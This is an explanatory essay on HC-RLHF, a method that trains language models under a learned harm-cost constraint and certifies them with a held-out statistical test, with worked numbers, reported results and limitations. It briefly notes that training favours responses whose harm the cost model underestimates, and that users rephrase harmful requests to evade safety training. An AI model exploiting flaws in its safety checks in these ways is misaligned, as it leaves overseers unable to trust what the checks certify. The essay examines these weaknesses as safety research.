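SAFE-BOCP needs someone to judge every trial, which is impractical for a language model that writes many thousands of responses during training. Developers can instead train a separate cost model to score how harmful each response is, and then limit the average score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test on held-out data. Its method, HC-RLHF, returns a new policy only if the test shows with high confidence that the policy's average cost is low enough. Here the policy is the language model, and an action is a whole response to a prompt.

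### From harm comparisons to a cost

HC-RLHF extends a method that Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers compare responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. A thorough answer to a dangerous question can therefore be the more helpful response and also the more harmful one. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harm comparisons train the cost model C. Both use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people find response y more harmful than y′ is

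σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A cost difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%.

This formula uses only differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave the predictions unchanged. Dai and colleagues use safety labels to set the zero point. Crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Extra terms in the training loss push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

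HC-RLHF omits these terms and trains the cost model on comparisons alone. It still treats a cost above zero as harmful, although the comparisons don't determine where zero lies.

Safe RLHF trains the policy to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Dai and colleagues first apply the constraint to every response, but replace it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that each response is safe. Their method has no confidence bound. The average cost during training may be below the limit by luck, or because the policy has adapted to the training prompts.

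### The Seldonian framework

HC-RLHF takes its confidence bound from a framework that Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) proposed in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. They call it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour g, which is positive for unacceptable solutions. An algorithm a that receives random data D must then satisfy

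Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm's designer has to ensure this, so the user only needs to recognise undesirable behaviour, not know how likely it is. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents an earlier algorithm with a guarantee of the same form. The user sets a minimum performance, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ.

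HC-RLHF follows the usual design of a Seldonian algorithm, which splits the data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate policy and the second to compute an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe because the user can keep the existing system.

The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, not the share of returned policies that are unsafe. If every candidate were slightly unsafe and δ were 5%, up to 5% of them would pass, and all of those would be unsafe. Conformal policy control bounds the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets. Prinster and colleagues note that neither type of guarantee strictly dominates the other.

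Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. In 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a treatment that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised such episodes. The simulator provided the blood sugar levels, so g measured the harm itself, whereas in HC-RLHF g comes from a learned model that may be wrong.

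### A strict training limit and a held-out test

For a limit τ, HC-RLHF defines g as the policy's expected cost minus τ. The test uses n responses to held-out prompts. If their costs have mean m and standard deviation s, the upper bound on the expected cost is

m + t × s/√n,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The policy passes if this bound is at most τ.

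Suppose τ is 0, δ is 0.05, and 1,000 responses have a mean cost of −0.12 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then t is 1.646 and the margin is 0.078, so the bound is about −0.04 and the policy passes. With a mean of −0.05, the bound would be about +0.03, and the result would be "No Solution Found".

A policy whose true average cost is exactly zero would fail this test about 95% of the time. HC-RLHF therefore trains the candidate under a stricter limit:

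m + K × s ≤ τ, with K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n.

B is the number of responses in a training batch, and t_B and t_n are the t quantiles for sample sizes B and n. With B = 128, n = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.50. If the standard deviation is 1.5, training pushes the average cost down to −0.74, although the test would accept −0.03. Chittepu and colleagues add this margin because training evaluates many policies on the same data, and some will look safe by luck. The margin makes a candidate more likely to pass, but the guarantee depends only on the test.

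### The t-test and Hoeffding's inequality

The t-test is exact only if the average cost over repeated samples follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, this is approximately true for large samples, but rare, very high costs can make the approximation poor. Suppose a policy's responses each have a cost of −0.05, except for one in 500 that has a cost of 30. The true average is then +0.01, so the policy is unsafe. A test with 1,000 responses contains no high-cost responses about 14% of the time, and the policy then passes, even though the test's nominal error rate is 5%.

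Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't require a normal distribution. It does require upper and lower limits on the cost, and its margin grows with the distance between them. If all costs lie between −10 and 10, the margin for 1,000 responses is 0.77, ten times that of the t-test. The policy with a mean of −0.12 would then have a bound of +0.65 and fail. It would need about 42,000 responses to pass, compared with about 420 under the t-test. Since the cost model scores responses automatically, 42,000 may still be practical.

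### Which responses the test scores

The guarantee covers the new policy only if the test scores that policy's own responses. The pseudocode for HC-RLHF applies the cost model to held-out pairs of prompts and responses without specifying where the responses came from. But Chittepu and colleagues describe the data set as a set of prompts and define g as an average over the new policy's responses. Their proof also requires the test's average score to be an unbiased estimate of g. The test therefore has to sample a new response from the candidate policy for each held-out prompt. If it used recorded responses, every candidate would get the same result.

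The pseudocode also compares the bound with zero without first subtracting the limit τ from the costs, which is correct only when τ is zero.

When the test uses new responses from the trained policy, an unsafe policy passes with probability at most δ. It can pass only if its true average cost is above the limit while the upper bound is not, and a valid upper bound falls below the true average with probability at most δ. The shift in responses caused by training is therefore not a problem, as in any test of a finished policy on fresh runs.

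A shift in the distribution of prompts would still invalidate the guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to get around the policy's training.

### Results for three language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the share of responses to which the cost model assigned a cost below zero. It also shows how GPT-4o-mini judged the responses against those of Safe RLHF on test prompts.

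| Model | Cost below zero | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 98–99% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97–98% | 49% / 18% / 33% | 57% / 14% / 29% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 99% | 46% / 25% / 29% | 55% / 15% / 30% |

With 100 prompts per comparison, the differences in harmlessness could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap at least as large as the one for Llama would occur about 6% of the time. The advantage in helpfulness is clearer but harder to explain, since a stricter safety constraint shouldn't make responses more helpful. HC-RLHF also uses a different training algorithm, which may account for some of the difference.

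The failure rate was measured only for the smallest model. In 30 trials with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the test and met the limit on a large held-out data set. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials without a failure would occur about 4% of the time, but these trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Because every candidate met the limit, the experiment shows that the strict training limit produced policies with a low learned cost, but not that the test would catch a policy that exceeded the limit.

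In a second experiment on Llama3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The researchers ran this comparison only once and note that one trial can't establish a failure rate.

### When the cost model underestimates harm

All these failure rates apply to the learned cost, not the true cost. Suppose the cost model underestimates the harm of the new policy's responses by 0.15 on average. In the example with a mean of −0.12, the true average cost is about +0.03, so the policy violates the limit even though it passed the test. A larger test wouldn't help, because 100,000 responses with the same mean would move the bound from −0.04 to −0.11 and the policy would still pass.

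A cost error of 0.15 is small on this scale. For two equally harmful responses, it changes the predicted probability that people call the first one worse from 50% to 54%. Training also favours responses whose cost the model underestimates, just as an optimiser favours unsafe plans that a learned constraint wrongly allows. The stricter training limit may make this worse, because it protects against sampling error by pushing the learned cost further down, which favours these responses more strongly.

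On held-out data, Dai and colleagues' cost models ranked 70% to 76% of pairs the way people did and matched 85% to 96% of human safety labels. These figures come from data similar to the training data, so they may not hold for responses from a policy trained against the model. Dai and colleagues repeated the process three times, each time collecting labels on responses from the latest policy and training a new cost model. This reduces the mismatch, but the last policy was still trained against a cost model whose training data included none of that policy's responses.

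The arbitrary zero is a further problem for HC-RLHF. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, a follow-up by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), reports that its starting policy had an average learned cost of about zero. If the same is true of HC-RLHF's cost model, passing the test with τ = 0 means only that the new policy is no more harmful on average than the starting policy. That could be a very low standard. People judged 53% of the responses from Safe RLHF's starting model harmful. That was a different model, but its developers had fine-tuned it on the same set of instructions.

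### Human labels or a posterior over costs

People could label a random sample of the new policy's responses as harmful or acceptable, which would measure the cost model's errors on those responses without depending on an arbitrary zero. Dai and colleagues collected such labels for their final policy and found that 2.45% of its responses were harmful. They don't give a confidence bound, but if five of 210 responses were harmful, about the same share, the 95% upper limit would be about 5%.

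The sample has to be random, because labelling only the responses with a high learned cost would be cheaper but would miss those whose harm the cost model underestimates. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers also agreed with one another on safety only 67% of the time.

A posterior over cost models could represent uncertainty about the learned cost model without new labels. Suppose the policy's true average cost has a normal posterior with mean −0.12 and standard deviation 0.15. The probability that the average is at most zero is 79%, so a chance constraint requiring 95% would reject the policy, even though it passed the t-test.

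But the posterior can be wrong too. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) infers a posterior over rewards in Atari games from preferences between demonstrations, and uses it to compute a 95% lower bound on a policy's performance. The bounds were good indicators of true performance in Enduro and Space Invaders. In Seaquest, a policy that did nothing had a very high lower bound even though it scored no points. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also keeps a posterior over the reward, but its guarantee concerns regret averaged over the prior, so it doesn't certify a particular policy.

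Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, seek a guarantee about the true reward from preference data alone. The user picks a starting policy, and their algorithm returns a worse one with probability at most δ. They report that it reliably met this guarantee in simulated robot tasks. Comparing a policy with a starting policy suits preference data because it doesn't require a zero point for the reward. However, any such guarantee needs an assumption about how preferences depend on the reward, and the guarantee can't show that the starting policy was safe.

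### Average cost and rare harms

Even with a perfect cost model, an average can hide serious harms. If 90% of responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful.

The 2026 follow-up to HC-RLHF addresses this with RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of learned costs. RAD compares the new policy with the starting policy at each quantile, adds up the improvements, and requires the total to reach a minimum, which was 10 in the experiments. It doesn't subtract cost increases at other quantiles, so a policy could meet the constraint by lowering the lowest 90% of costs by 12 each, for a total of 10.8, while making the most harmful 10% worse. RAD can reduce this risk by giving the highest costs more weight.

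In experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses had a cost below zero, compared with 88% to 97% for seven versions of RAD. The best result came from the version that considers only the worst 10% of costs. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged that version's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of cases and more harmful in 25%.

RAD has no held-out test, so it doesn't provide HC-RLHF's guarantee. Developers could add a test that counts harmful responses instead of averaging their costs, since the Seldonian framework lets the user choose the constraint function g. If 15 of 1,000 new responses had a cost above the limit, an exact binomial bound would put the true share of such responses at no more than 2.3% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't require costs to be normally distributed or bounded, but the count would still depend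 on the cost model's scores unless people labeled the responses.
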